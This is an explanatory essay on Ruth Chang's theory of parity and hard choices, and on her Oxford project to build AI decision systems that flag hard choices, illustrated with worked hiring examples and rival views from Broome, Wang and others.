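# Ruth Chang's Proposal for AI That Recognizes Parity and Returns Hard Choices to People

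## Hard choices, parity and commitment

The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that AI systems that make decisions for people should be able to recognize hard choices. In a hard choice, as she defines it, the options are comparable, but neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". When the system recognized a hard choice, it would stop and ask a person to decide, and the answer would shape how it ranks later cases. Chang holds the Chair of Jurisprudence at Oxford. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, she leads a small team of engineers and philosophers there who are developing the idea.

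Chang's proposal addresses value alignment, the problem of making machines act in line with human values. In a February 2025 lecture, described in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang distinguished values from preferences, since people can consistently prefer things that have little value. One common approach to alignment is to put a "human in the loop" by designing a system so that a person must give input at some point in its decision process. For instance, a soldier has to launch the autonomous weapon, or a programmer enters the weights for the factors in a decision. In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang instead wants a person to give input when the system faces a hard choice. She thinks it unrealistic to confine machines to giving advice, since algorithms already choose the news people read and decide who qualifies for a mortgage.

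All of this depends on whether there are such choices, and on what a person can do in one that a coin cannot.

### The small-improvement argument

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, starts with dessert. A diner can have lemon sorbet or apple pie, and the only thing that matters is which tastes better to that diner right now. The argument then goes:

1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
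2. The pie with whipped cream tastes better than the pie without.
3. The pie with whipped cream still does not taste better than the sorbet.

If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, anything better than the plain pie would also be better than the sorbet. For example, if both rated 7 and adding cream raised the pie to 7.2, the pie with cream would be better than the sorbet. But by step 3 it is not, so the plain pie and the sorbet are not equally good.

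The improved pie must be definitely better than the original, so if one dollop makes no noticeable difference, the diner can add another, and some cinnamon, until it is. Chang chose an example about taste because the diner has authority over the answer and no hidden fact could overturn it. She cites experimental work by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter suggesting that people do make judgments of this kind.

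Before Chang, Joseph Raz and others took the argument to show that the options cannot be compared at all. That conclusion follows if one accepts trichotomy, the assumption that if two options are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good. Trichotomy holds for length and weight, but Chang sees no reason to expect it to hold for tastiness or justice, because values have qualities as well as amounts.

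### Why the options are still comparable

If neither of two options is better and they are not equally good, they might still be incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses an example about artists to argue that some such options are comparable. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they pass the small-improvement test because a slightly better Michelangelo still would not be more creative than Mozart. Now imagine Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. A series of small improvements, each in a single respect, could turn Talentlessi into Michelangelo. Chang's premise is that between items this different, one small change in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If that is right, Mozart is comparable with the sculptor at every step,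 and so with Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, a fourth relation must hold.

Chang gives an exception to the premise. Suppose the only rule for comparing two societies is that one is better if somebody gains and nobody loses. Well-being levels of (10, 9) and (9, 10) are then incomparable. Raising the 9 in the second pair to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so a small change has made the two comparable. She therefore limits the premise to cases where people can trade one consideration off against another. The argument also has the form of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to matter, yet the heap eventually disappears. Chang concedes the resemblance but denies that her argument depends on it. Someone who thinks hard choices are merely vague could still use the resemblance to challenge her.

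*Hard Choices* describes parity, the fourth relation, through the difference between the options. When one option is better, the difference favors it. When they are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference is nonzero but favors neither. Options tend to be on a par when they are very different in kind but in the same neighborhood of value overall. For example, two student essays might both deserve a B, one original but badly developed and the other solid but derivative. Chang admits that "neighborhood" is a rough notion.

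Two options can both be on a par with a third even when one is better than the other. For example, pie with cream and plain pie are both on a par with sorbet, but pie with cream is better than plain pie. No single list of scores can reproduce this pattern, because either two scores are equal or one is higher.

### Four explanations of a hard choice

Parity competes with other accounts of why a choice is hard, and each account permits something different.

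| Why the choice is hard | What a person may do |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty: one option is better, or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Gather information, or gamble |
| Incomparability: no relation of value holds between the options | Pick arbitrarily |
| Vagueness: "better" has no sharp boundary here | Stipulate a sharper meaning |
| Parity: the options are comparable, but neither better nor equal | Commit or drift |

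The sorbet example is meant to rule out the natural explanation that a hard choice is hard because we are uncertain which option is better. But nobody has the same authority over which of two careers is better as they have over desserts, so a sceptic can accept the example and still insist that one career is better, though no one knows which. In reply, Chang imagines a hiring committee that has studied everything two philosophers have written, argued about it, collected opinions from around the world, and concluded that neither shows more talent. She says the committee has positive evidence that neither is better, and does not merely lack evidence that one is. The distinction is fair, but this example supports her less strongly than the dessert example, since a careful committee can be wrong.

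Incomparability would put the choice beyond the reach of reason, and *Hard Choices* treats that as implausible for careers and marriages, which people choose as rational agents if they choose anything that way. Raz thinks it can be rational to choose between incomparable fruits, say by taking the pear because one wants it. Chang answers that if the wanting is relevant, it should have counted in the comparison to begin with, and the pear would have come out better. (Lacking a common unit is a separate matter. No unit measures apple pie against a lifetime's achievement, and it is still clear which is worth more.)

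More philosophers support vagueness than any other rival to parity. The dispute between the two views is largely about what a person may do in a hard choice.

### Coins, commitment and drifting

Chang claims that when options are on a par, it is "never intrinsically permissible to flip a coin", meaning that how the options relate to each other never makes a toss permissible. On her account, it does in cases of equality, uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness. Under uncertainty, the chooser faces two black boxes and may as well toss. If the options are incomparable, there is no comparison for the toss to go against, and if they are vague, one way of sharpening the concept is as good as another. Her reason for treating parity differently seems to be that the options differ in ways that matter to the choice, and a coin toss ignores those differences.

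Extrinsic grounds come from outside the comparison. In "Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?", a chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Chang mentions low stakes, lack of time and side benefits as extrinsic grounds for simply declaring one option the winner. The ban on tossing a coin therefore has exceptions. For example, someone with a train to catch may toss a coin to choose lunch. Extrinsic grounds can also count against tossing a coin. Chang (2025), in the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, notes that judges have a duty not to decide cases arbitrarily, whatever the merits on each side.

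A person who faces a hard choice and has time to spare should commit or drift. *Hard Choices* describes committing as putting oneself behind some feature of an option. Chang distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts outside the person, from reasons that come from the person's own will. Someone's given reasons for philosophy and for law might be on a par. By committing to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, this person acquires a new reason to choose it and may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Someone else might commit to the financial security of law and have most reason to become a lawyer, and neither would be making a mistake about careers.

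A person can make a commitment in this sense alone and undo it a moment later if their will gives out, whereas a promise needs another person to take it up. Commitments create reasons only where the given reasons leave room, so nobody can will a reason to commit murder. Chang defends the existence of commitments partly by appealing to freedom. She argues that if all reasons came from outside us, being rational would amount to finding out what they require and obeying.

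Drifting is choosing an option for a reason without standing behind it. A person might go into law because it is safe or because it will please their parents. "Law schools are populated with drifters", Chang writes. She counts drifting as rational because neither option goes against the balance of given reasons. But in a 2026 interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, she says it "would be a shame".

The account of drifting is in some tension with the ban on coin-tossing. The drifter and the coin-tosser both end up with an option that reason allows, and neither has committed to it. Unlike the coin-tosser, the drifter acted on some consideration in the option's favor, even if only a weak one like least resistance. That difference is real, but the case against coin-tossing relies heavily on it.

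### Broome's case for vagueness

John Broome thinks philosophers can do without parity. His chapter in Andersson and Herlitz, "Incommensurateness Is Vagueness", uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who is torn between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French in Britain. Suppose that on Monday the student chooses to stay rather than take a reasonably safe route to Britain. The safe route closes overnight, and on Tuesday he chooses a more dangerous route over staying. He now faces the dangerous crossing when he could have had the safer one. If staying was on a par with both crossings, each choice was permissible and he did nothing wrong. Broome thinks the student should have some protection against ending up with the worse crossing.

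Vagueness can explain why the student was wrong to turn down the safe crossing on Monday and then take the dangerous one on Tuesday. If "better" is a vague word, then on every way of making it precise, either the safe crossing is better than staying, and he chose wrongly on Monday, or it is not, in which case staying is better than the dangerous crossing, and he chose wrongly on Tuesday. So he definitely went wrong, even though there may be no fact about which day he did. Commitment could help the defender of parity here, because a student who had committed himself to his mother on Monday might have had most reason to stay on Tuesday too. But Broome points out that Chang allows drifting, and this reply does not apply to a student who drifted on Monday.

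Chang, replying in the same volume, accepts the result and defends it. Her example is someone who turns down investment banking for interior design, then leaves design for a banking career identical to the original except that it has no year-end bonus. This person ends up worse off than necessary through a series of rational choices, which Chang calls "normative leakage". She thinks this is what a life with changes of direction looks like, and writes that "the freedom to leak normativity is what hard cases are for." If every such change contained a mistake, people would have far less room to determine their own lives.

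She also argues that stipulation can settle a vague case but not a hard choice. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, anyone who needs an answer can stipulate one, and the matter is closed. But if someone declares that banking is a better career than interior design, how the two compare remains as open as before. The same is true when a teacher declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's. The stakes there are low, so the question that remains cannot just be anxiety about high stakes. Chang also doubts that careers line up on a scale from worse to better in the way Broome's argument requires, because a small change to a career can bring in a new consideration or spoil the balance of the whole.

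The dispute over leakage is about whether the banker without a bonus made a mistake somewhere, and it is hard to see what would settle that for someone who does not already lean one way. The point about stipulation is a stronger objection, but mostly to a simpler view than Broome's. On his account, permissibility comes in degrees. The more dangerous the crossing, the less permissible it is to go, and going and staying are never both definitely permissible. Broome therefore need not accept that a vague comparison always makes it permissible to decide by tossing a coin, and a machine built on his theory would not automatically be entitled to do so.

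### Lisbon or Barcelona

Wang (2025), who agrees that hard choices exist, raises a different worry in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, a paper mainly about whether AI agents can identify such choices at all. Wang compares Sartre's student with a person choosing between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper. Tossing a coin often seems unfitting for the student, but for the traveler, Wang writes, "arbitrarily picking an option seems entirely appropriate".

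Chang cannot reply that the holiday is too trivial to be a hard choice, because *Hard Choices* includes choices between hairstyles, desserts and toaster ovens. In the Cherwell interview, she also rules out tossing a coin between chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream. She can reply that low stakes are an extrinsic ground for tossing a coin, so the traveler may do so even though nothing in the relation between Lisbon and Barcelona permits it. This saves her claim but makes it harder to test, because she can attribute cases where a coin seems fine to low stakes and cases where it seems wrong to parity. Wang could just as well say that the stakes explain both.

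High stakes probably do not fully explain why it can be wrong to pick arbitrarily in a hard choice. A patient whose life depends on taking one of two identical pills can take either, so the difference in kind between the options must matter too. Chang's claim that arbitrary picking is never appropriate in hard choices is doubtful because it allows no exceptions.

If arbitrary picking is permissible between options on a par, a machine could accurately flag a hard case and then pick at random itself without doing anything wrong. The argument for returning the choice to people would then need another ground. Chang partly concedes this in the 2025 draft. She allows that people who reject parity could still use much of the framework, provided they accept that some rankings have gaps, but says they would have trouble defending commit-or-drift and would need to modify the design. She also suggests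 that a machine might skip hard cases that don't significantly affect the result.

High stakes might supply the missing ground. Chang suggests another in the Cherwell interview, where she compares AI to well-meaning parents who decide what their child will do for a living, where to live and whom to marry. Even if none of their choices is bad, the child ends up as the person the parents wanted, having decided very little. This complaint holds even if arbitrary picking is permissible, because it concerns who chooses. It is persuasive about careers and marriages but has little force for a weekend in Lisbon. When a firm chooses between two applicants, it is less clear whose life the choice is supposed to express.

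## How a machine could recognize that options are on a par

A system can return hard choices to people only if it can tell which choices are hard. Chang thinks current systems cannot do this, because their designers make two mistakes about values. Hiring software illustrates both.

### Two mistakes in one hiring system

No database records who the best candidate for a job is, so engineers building hiring software use something they can measure instead. In the lecture that Cheng describes, Chang's example was a system that looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff. In the 2025 draft, Chang names Amazon, whose recruitment software learned from the company's past hires. Most of them were men, and the software marked applicants down for entries such as captaining a women's chess club. Past hiring served as a proxy for merit, meaning a measurable, non-evaluative fact used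 in place of a value. Chang objects to relying on one proxy across a wide range of circumstances, since different circumstances call for different proxies.

The other mistake concerns trade-offs. A good hire is productive and works well with colleagues, and few applicants are the best at both. Software that matches CVs never weighs productivity against teamwork and just reproduces whatever balance past managers struck. Other engineers give each criterion a weight and adjust the weights until the resulting rankings seem right. Chang replies in the draft that weights which work in a few test cases may fail in new ones, because how much a quality matters depends on the rest of the case. She also thinks both methods assume trichotomy, which means the machine can only choose A, choose B, or declare them equal and pick at random.

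Chang would add "hard choice" as a fourth output. In her interview with Cherwell, she says that if AI models had no way to treat two options as equally good, we would obviously change them. She thinks we should likewise change them to recognize parity.

### Evaluative inputs and small models

The redesign also replaces proxies with evaluative facts as inputs. For example, a hiring system would process the fact that an applicant is a productive worker instead of where the applicant went to school. The draft suggests collecting such facts from people in a position to judge, or inferring them from evidence such as colleagues' online complaints that someone never stops working. Chang says this doesn't bring proxies back, because the posts only help establish the evaluative fact, and the system ranks people by that fact.

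This is not entirely convincing. A manager who underrates women will probably underrate their productivity too, so biased judgments could do much the same damage as biased hiring records. But a committee can more easily dispute a productivity score than a score for resembling past employees.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) argue in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that a machine needs evaluative information in its training data whether or not any options are on a par, because differences in descriptive facts do not match differences in value. For example, a person's first car makes a large difference to their life, but the tenth makes very little. Lying is usually bad but can be good in a game that calls for bluffing.

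Chang also wants many small models instead of one large one. Each would cover situations in which the same criteria matter, which could include several different tasks. A widget factory, a university department and a hospital look for different things in a new employee, so each would need its own model. She expects the boundaries between models to be mostly intuitive, with philosophers of value and people who know the field helping to draw them.

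In a note to the draft, Chang concedes that a future AI might be able to keep track of which proxy works in which circumstances, though she thinks this would be very hard. If it is possible, her objection to proxies depends partly on the current limits of machines and gets weaker as large models improve.

### Fine's approximate differences

The mathematics comes from Kit Fine, a logician and philosopher on Chang's team, and little of it is public. The draft cites an unpublished manuscript and describes the basic idea, which is to represent approximate differences in value between options rather than the value of each option. This makes sense because no single list of scores can reproduce the pattern of parity. With approximate differences, two options can remain on a par after one is slightly improved.

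Chang sketches a hiring system in which machine learning ranks the candidates on each criterion and a rule-based program combines the rankings. Each criterion's weight would be an interval, or Fine might express the weights as ratios of importance. The interval version seems open to Chang's complaint about general weights, because the weights are still set before the system compares a particular pair of candidates. Limiting each model to one kind of situation reduces this problem but does not remove it.

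### An illustration with three candidates

This example is illustrative and is not Chang's algorithm. Candidate A scores 9 out of 10 for productivity and 5 for teamwork, while candidate B scores 5 and 9. If each criterion has a weight of 0.5, both candidates total 7, so an ordinary system reports a tie. Raising A's productivity score to 9.2 brings A's total to 7.1, and A wins.

Now suppose the firm accepts any weight for productivity from 0.4 to 0.6. The table shows the first candidate's lead over the second at three of these weights. F is another applicant, with scores of (1, 5.5).

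| Comparison | Lead at 0.4 | Lead at 0.5 | Lead at 0.6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | Hard choice |
| Improved A over B | −0.72 | +0.1 | +0.92 | Hard choice |
| Improved A over A | +0.08 | +0.1 | +0.12 | Choose improved A |
| A over F | +2.9 | +3.75 | +4.6 | Choose A |

B beats A at a weight of 0.4, and A beats B at 0.6. The same conflict remains after A's small improvement, so the system flags the case. A larger improvement, such as raising A's teamwork from 5 to 6.5, would settle it because A would then beat B at every weight in the range.

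F is slightly better than A at teamwork, so neither candidate dominates the other by being at least as good on both criteria and better on one. But A easily beats F at every acceptable weight, so a system that flagged every pair without dominance would send the committee many easy cases. The range of weights also makes Chang's rough notion of a "neighborhood" of value somewhat more precise, since it places A in the same neighborhood as B but not F.

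As a side effect, the coin-flip output almost disappears, because two candidates tie at both 0.4 and 0.6 only if they have identical scores on both criteria.

### Wang's Identification Problem

Wang argues that AI agents built to optimize several objectives cannot identify hard choices, and calls this the Identification Problem. Such agents usually combine their objectives into a single score. In the example, the score is tied at first and favors A after the improvement, but it never indicates a hard choice.

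Treating any gap of less than 0.5 as hard would not fix this. The rule would flag a choice between candidates with (7.2, 7.2) and (7, 7), even though the first is better in both respects. Closeness is also the wrong thing to measure because, as Chang insists in the draft, the difference in value between options on a par can be very large.

Another method keeps the objectives separate and returns the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. Both applicants are on the front whether the firm is choosing between A and B or between A and F, so the front does not distinguish a hard choice from an easy one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related criticism, that such methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it". The firm still has to hire somebody, and choosing from the front means trading off the objectives.

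Entropy, which measures how evenly a system spreads its probability over the options, doesn't reliably identify parity either. A system that gives candidates A and B a 50% chance each has the highest possible entropy for two options, but it would have the same entropy if the candidates were identical or if it had no information about them. A system that happened to use a weight of 0.6 might give A a high probability, so its entropy would be low even though the choice is hard.

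As a remedy, Wang suggests an ensemble of evaluators that weigh the objectives differently. The ensemble ranks one option above another only if all its members agree. Three evaluators with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all prefer A to F but disagree about A and B. A majority vote would hide the hard choice, because two of the three prefer the improved A to B.

The example treats every score as known, but a real firm has to guess how productive an applicant will be, which makes the problem harder. In *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, Schoenfield (2014) defends a constraint that she thinks any satisfactory decision theory must meet. She argues that this constraint rules out every theory then in the literature that represents values by a set of functions, as an ensemble does.

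### What disagreement among the weights means

The calculation does not depend on parity. Someone who thinks productivity has a correct but unknown weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would calculate the same table. So would someone who thinks "better hire" is vague and that each weight is one way to make it precise. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) likewise uses one framework for an agent who is uncertain how to weigh compassion against honesty and for an agent who thinks it wrong to put them on one scale.

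More information can help to separate these explanations. If the range shrinks as the committee learns what its best employees have in common, at least part of the disagreement was uncertainty. If the range doesn't shrink, the cause could be parity, vagueness, or ignorance that no research could remove. Schulz's *Parity versus Ignorance* defends the view that hard choices are cases of such ignorance, and no output of the ensemble could refute that view.

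This matters for the design because the right response differs. A machine should try to reduce uncertainty before it asks a person to decide. It could also look for better options. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* shows that describing the options more finely can reveal one that is at least as good on every value and better on some, which resolves the dilemma without weighing the values against each other. For example, the firm might find that A would score (9, 9) with a good mentor. Hiring A and providing the mentor would then dominate hiring B.

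Somebody also has to set the range, and small changes to it can change the result. If the range ran from 0.49 to 0.6 instead of from 0.4 to 0.6, the improved A would beat B at every weight, and the machine would not flag the choice as hard. The edges of the range also seem too sharp. With the original range, raising a candidate's scores from (9, 6.3) to (9, 6.4) turns a hard choice against B into a win, though it is difficult to believe that the values themselves change at that point.

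Chang's objection to engineers choosing weights also applies if engineers set the range on their own. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that mathematics alone cannot resolve the vagueness in debates about safe and ethical AI, and that people must deliberate about how a system is developed and where it will operate. Chang suspects that the cases they have in mind involve parity, because she sees no clear reason to deliberate about cases that are merely vague. Whether the cases involve vagueness or parity, setting the range requires a judgment about what matters in the job, and the people responsible for the hiring should probably make it.

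### Parity between pairs

Laitinen and Sahlgren raise the technical difficulty that parity, unlike "better than" and "equally good", is not transitive. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. But X can be on a par with Y, and Y with Z, without X being on a par with Z, as with the two pies and the sorbet. A ranking that put A, B and the improved A in one band would hide that the improved A is better than A.

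Laitinen and Sahlgren infer that engineers would need a new kind of training data that describes pairs of items. They compare parity to love, since a list of facts about each of two people does not establish whether one loves the other. A hundred applicants form 4,950 pairs, so such data could become very large.

The example suggests that the difficulty is smaller for a system with explicit criteria than for one that has to learn parity directly from people's verdicts. A system with explicit criteria needs only two scores for each candidate and one range of weights to work out the verdict on any pair.

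In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person with several priorities that can conflict. They distinguish conflict, such as choosing between saving your mother and saving a thousand strangers, from indifference, such as choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. In their simulations, a system learned a person's preferences from considerably fewer questions when the person could report being undecided. This helped even when the report did not distinguish conflict from indifference. Conflict in their sense is broader than parity, and simulated people are easier to question than real ones, but the result suggests that "hard choice" can be a useful answer to collect.

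### Do language models already recognize hard choices?

Chang writes in her chapter *Human in the Loop!* that "current technological design makes no room for hard choices". She grants that some sophisticated systems allow for uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness, but claims that they leave out parity.

Taken literally, the claim looks too strong. If a person asks a chatbot whether to become a lawyer or a philosopher, it can answer that neither career is better and that they are not equally good. Chang's own team is relying on a similar ability. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law, the team is exploring how language models could help people with personal hard choices, and is prototyping an app that identifies whether a choice is hard, explains the values at stake and asks the user about possible commitments.

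Wang's argument about how agents optimize suggests the reply that a model's ability to describe a choice as hard does not show that it would treat the choice as hard when it acts. A model could write a paragraph about parity and then, when told to rank five hundred applicants, produce a list from 1 to 500. Flanigan and Si's work supports part of this reply. Developers often train language models on comparisons in which a person has to pick the better of two responses. The standard statistical models for such data reduce each comparison to a difference between two scores and treat any indecision as noise.

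Recent experiments show that models tend to take sides. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) presented people and frontier models with conflicts between values, and set aside answers that changed when the options were reordered. Where the models sided with most people, 52% to 74% of people chose the majority side, while the models chose it in 87% to 99% of trials. This fits Chang's complaint that AI forces a ranking. However, a divided population does not prove that anyone found the choice hard, since people on both sides may have been certain. The experiment also treats participants who changed their answers as nearly indifferent, though someone whose options were on a par might change their answer too.

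*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) gave eight models five versions of each dilemma and made them choose between two answers. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in 57% to 69% of cases. An ensemble of reworded questions would therefore flag 31% to 43% of these cases for disagreement, and many of the flags might reflect the wording rather than the values.

Conflicting principles cause a related problem when people train and evaluate models. Harvard SEAS's *SEAS researchers expose hidden alignment discretion shaping AI behavior* describes research in which annotators often overrode what the written rules suggested and different models learned very different priorities among values such as helpfulness and safety. Wang does not count this as evidence of incommensurability. That seems right, because people can apply principles inconsistently even when one option is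 clearly better.

A more direct experiment would give models all four outputs and run the small-improvement test. A model that recognized parity would call A and B a hard choice, say the same after A's productivity rose to 9.2, and pick A over F without calling that choice hard. Its answers would stay the same if the candidates appeared in a different order, or if it were making the hiring decision instead of just discussing it.

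If an ensemble can pass such a test, Chang may be wrong about how much has to change. She told Cherwell that AI models need a fundamental rewiring of their architecture. The calculation in the example needs only ordinary scores, several sets of weights and a rule about disagreement, which engineers could add to an existing system. Getting trustworthy scores for productivity and teamwork looks harder.

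### The Oxford project

Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes lead the project to build the Parity Model, the decision model with "hard choice" as a fourth output. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists it among 20 projects chosen from more than 300 applications. Each received a seed grant of up to £200,000 for about a year's work.

The Oxford Faculty of Law's page describes simplified "toy" models, with recruitment as a main focus. The team includes the engineer Luigi Bonassi, who is working on the rule-based version, and Sian Gooding of Google DeepMind, who is working on the language-model version. Chang admits in the draft that building and using the model involves many difficulties. Neither the Oxford page nor the February 2026 Cherwell interview reports test results, and the team does not appear to have published a working system or an evaluation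 of one.

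## What the person decides and how the machine responds

When a system flags a hard choice, a person has to settle it. Others also want a person in the loop, but Chang gives that person an unusual job.

### Other ways to put a person in the loop

Designers of autonomous weapons often give a person control over the last step. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang distinguishes a person who must launch the weapon from one who can only abort, for instance when the machine decides to use a cluster bomb. Engineers call the second role being "on the loop", and Chang thinks it is not enough. In a newspaper interview, *how to think rationally*, she imagines a president considering a drone strike on a compound that may hold a wanted terrorist and also civilians. If an algorithm has already weighed the chance of killing the terrorist against the lives at risk, it may rank the strike above holding back even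 when the two are on a par. The president can still refuse, but isn't told that the choice was hard.

A person can also set the weights, for instance by telling hiring software to give productivity a weight of 0.5. That gives the person more influence, but they set the weights before anyone has applied, when nobody knows what trade-offs there will be between applicants.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes a more ambitious design in which the machine starts out uncertain about its reward function, the formula that scores outcomes, and learns it by observing people or interacting with them. Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, calls this ingenious but objects that some values do not exist until people choose. For example, one person gives up fancy meals to make full use of an artistic talent, while another accepts drudgery for a big house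 and garden. In her view, both settled how much money matters by making a commitment, not by discovering the answer. Because a commitment is an act of will, she argues, "observing our behaviour won't uncover" exactly what it is.

In the 2025 draft, Chang adds two practical complaints. At some point the machine will treat its learning as complete, and it may have learned the wrong thing. People also leave most limits on their wishes unstated. For example, someone who wants to go to the store probably doesn't want to go every day.

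Chang's objection to Russell's design applies to hard choices before the person has made a commitment. A machine built to find out what people already value would respond to such a choice by gathering more evidence, even though there is no commitment yet to find. If the machine never stopped learning, it could pick up the commitment after the person had made it. In Chang's design, the person's decision can change which option is better, whereas in Russell's the person informs the machine, and in the others the person approves its actions or configures it.

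### From the flag to the new ranking

In a hard choice, Chang writes in a passage of the chapter that Wang quotes, "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". She described what happens next in Ben Yeoh's 2024 podcast, using a hospital that must divide its money between preterm babies and patients with diabetes. The draft works through a hiring case. Applied to candidates A (9, 5) and B (5, 9) from the earlier illustration, with a weight for productivity anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the procedure runs as follows:

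1. The machine stops and reports that A and B are on a par.
2. It shows the committee how they differ: A is more productive, and B is better at teamwork.
3. The committee reads both files and discusses which value the firm can stand behind.
4. It commits or drifts, and tells the machine which.
5. The machine records the answer and carries on.

If the committee commits to productivity, the machine makes the smallest change that ranks A first. A and B tie at a weight of 0.5, so if weights move in steps of 0.01, the range narrows to 0.51–0.6. A now leads by 0.08 at the bottom of the range and 0.8 at the top. If the committee drifts toward A, the machine records that the firm selected A, but it doesn't change the range and continues to treat the pair as hard.

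The difference matters when candidates C (8, 5) and D (6, 7) apply. D leads by 0.4 at one end of the old range, and C leads by 0.4 at the other.

| Pair | After committing to productivity (0.51–0.6) | After drifting toward A (0.4–0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Choose A | Hard choice, with a note that the firm selected A |
| C and D | Choose C | Hard choice |
| A and a slightly improved B (5.2, 9) | Hard choice | Hard choice |

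If the committee had committed to teamwork, the range would have become 0.4–0.49, and B and D would have won. Chang accepts that later verdicts depend on which hard choices came up earlier and how people answered them, because she thinks human values develop this way. A firm can also reconsider, and in the draft she imagines one that gives team spirit more weight again after five years of very high productivity and low morale.

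Chang wants the machine to keep its other rankings fixed, but even the smallest change can settle other hard choices. Narrowing the range preserves every existing winner, because a candidate who wins at all weights from 0.4 to 0.6 also wins from 0.51 to 0.6. It cannot keep C and D a hard choice, though, because they tie at exactly 0.5, as A and B do. Any range that puts A above B throughout also puts C above D, even if the committee has never looked at them.

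The change can also be too small. The last row of the table shows that raising B's productivity from 5 to 5.2 brings the hard choice back, which may surprise a committee that thought it had committed to productivity. Laitinen and Sahlgren write that someone who commits to one option over another can still face a hard choice when the rejected option gets slightly better. An engineer can't work out how far to move a number from the statement "We stand behind productivity." It would help if the machine showed the committee several pairs that the new range would settle before recording the commitment.

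Chang suggests in the draft that a committee might commit to something the program's existing criteria and weights don't cover, such as choosing a member of an underrepresented group. Engineers would then have to add a criterion. She reads Finland's Non-Discrimination Act as allowing such a choice when applicants have roughly the same qualifications.

Chang hopes that the procedure will also reduce bias. In *how to think rationally*, she argues that there is less room for prejudice when a firm discusses what it can stand behind than when it compares individual applicants in minute detail. This seems optimistic, because a committee that has seen both applicants' files can pick whichever value favors the person it already likes.

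### A commitment nobody made

Suppose the committee tells the machine that it has committed to productivity when it has not. The machine narrows the range and, as a result, later chooses C over D without flagging the choice for the committee, even though it was a hard choice by the committee's actual values.

Chang also describes the opposite error, in which an easy case starts to look hard. Shifting a range can cause this, though narrowing it cannot. If the machine had moved the whole range up to 0.51–0.71, it would flag the choice between E (6, 8) and G (7, 6) as hard, because G wins at a weight of 0.7. E wins at every weight in the original range.

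When people report whether they committed or drifted, honest mistakes are probably a bigger danger than lies. A committee that drifts toward the more productive candidate ten times leaves the same hiring record as one that committed to productivity at the start, so the machine has to ask the members which they did, and they have to know. Chang grants in the draft that a person's self-conception can be pure delusion. Presumably people can also be wrong about whether they have committed, and a committee can mistake the chair's enthusiasm for a commitment by the firm. If the answer is unclear, the machine should record drifting, since that changes no weights.

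### The argument from agency

Chang wants to return hard choices to people mainly because people make themselves who they are through their commitments. Her example in *how to think rationally* is new parents. Their commitment to the child changes their reasons from then on, so they find the latest iPhone less attractive and start to care about violin lessons and playdates. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) compares a person making an ordinary decision to a detective looking for the best answer. In a hard choice there is no best answer to find, and "we are not detectives but authors".

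The interviewer for Cherwell asked Chang whether an AI that forces rankings would do much damage, given that it would still get the easy cases right. Chang answered with her comparison to well-meaning parents. The child gives up some of the power to become one sort of person and not another, and people use that power when they make hard choices.

The analogy is persuasive in large part because the parents decide so much, but it leaves out the child's later life. People can commit to something that someone else picked for them. A doctor whose parents insisted on medicine, for example, may come to commit to it at forty. Chang's own history suggests that people can also choose something without committing to it. She told Yeoh that she went to law school without being able to commit to law, and learned by trying it that she never would.

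A person might also commit to letting others choose. A monk who takes a vow of obedience commits himself to a life in which the abbot settles many hard choices, and Chang's theory would probably count that as a real commitment. Someone could likewise decide to let an app plan every holiday. So the argument from agency supports a rule that machines should not settle people's hard choices without their agreement, but it doesn't show that a machine must return each one.

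Kozlovski would disagree, holding that people need to commit when options are on a par and that delegating such choices fundamentally harms their agency. On this view, whether to delegate a choice depends on its structure rather than its stakes, since people reasonably let AI trade stocks and drive cars. But driving is an awkward example. As Wang notes, it may involve many hard choices, and handing them all to the driver would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and create serious safety hazards.

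### If the machine could predict the commitment

A machine that has worked with a committee for years might predict that the committee will commit to productivity, which would make waiting for the meeting seem unnecessary.

In the lecture that Cheng describes, Chang replies that a predicted commitment is not an actual one. If the machine acts on the prediction and the person never commits, the machine's values will differ from the person's. This follows from her theory, in which the extra value of productivity depends on the committee actually committing, just as a promise creates an obligation only if somebody makes it, however predictable it was.

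The reply is a better argument against letting the machine set the weights than against letting it choose. A and B are on a par before the meeting, so hiring A is already rationally permissible. The machine could select A today without adding a false value to the system, as long as it left the range at 0.4–0.6 and narrowed it only if the committee really did commit.

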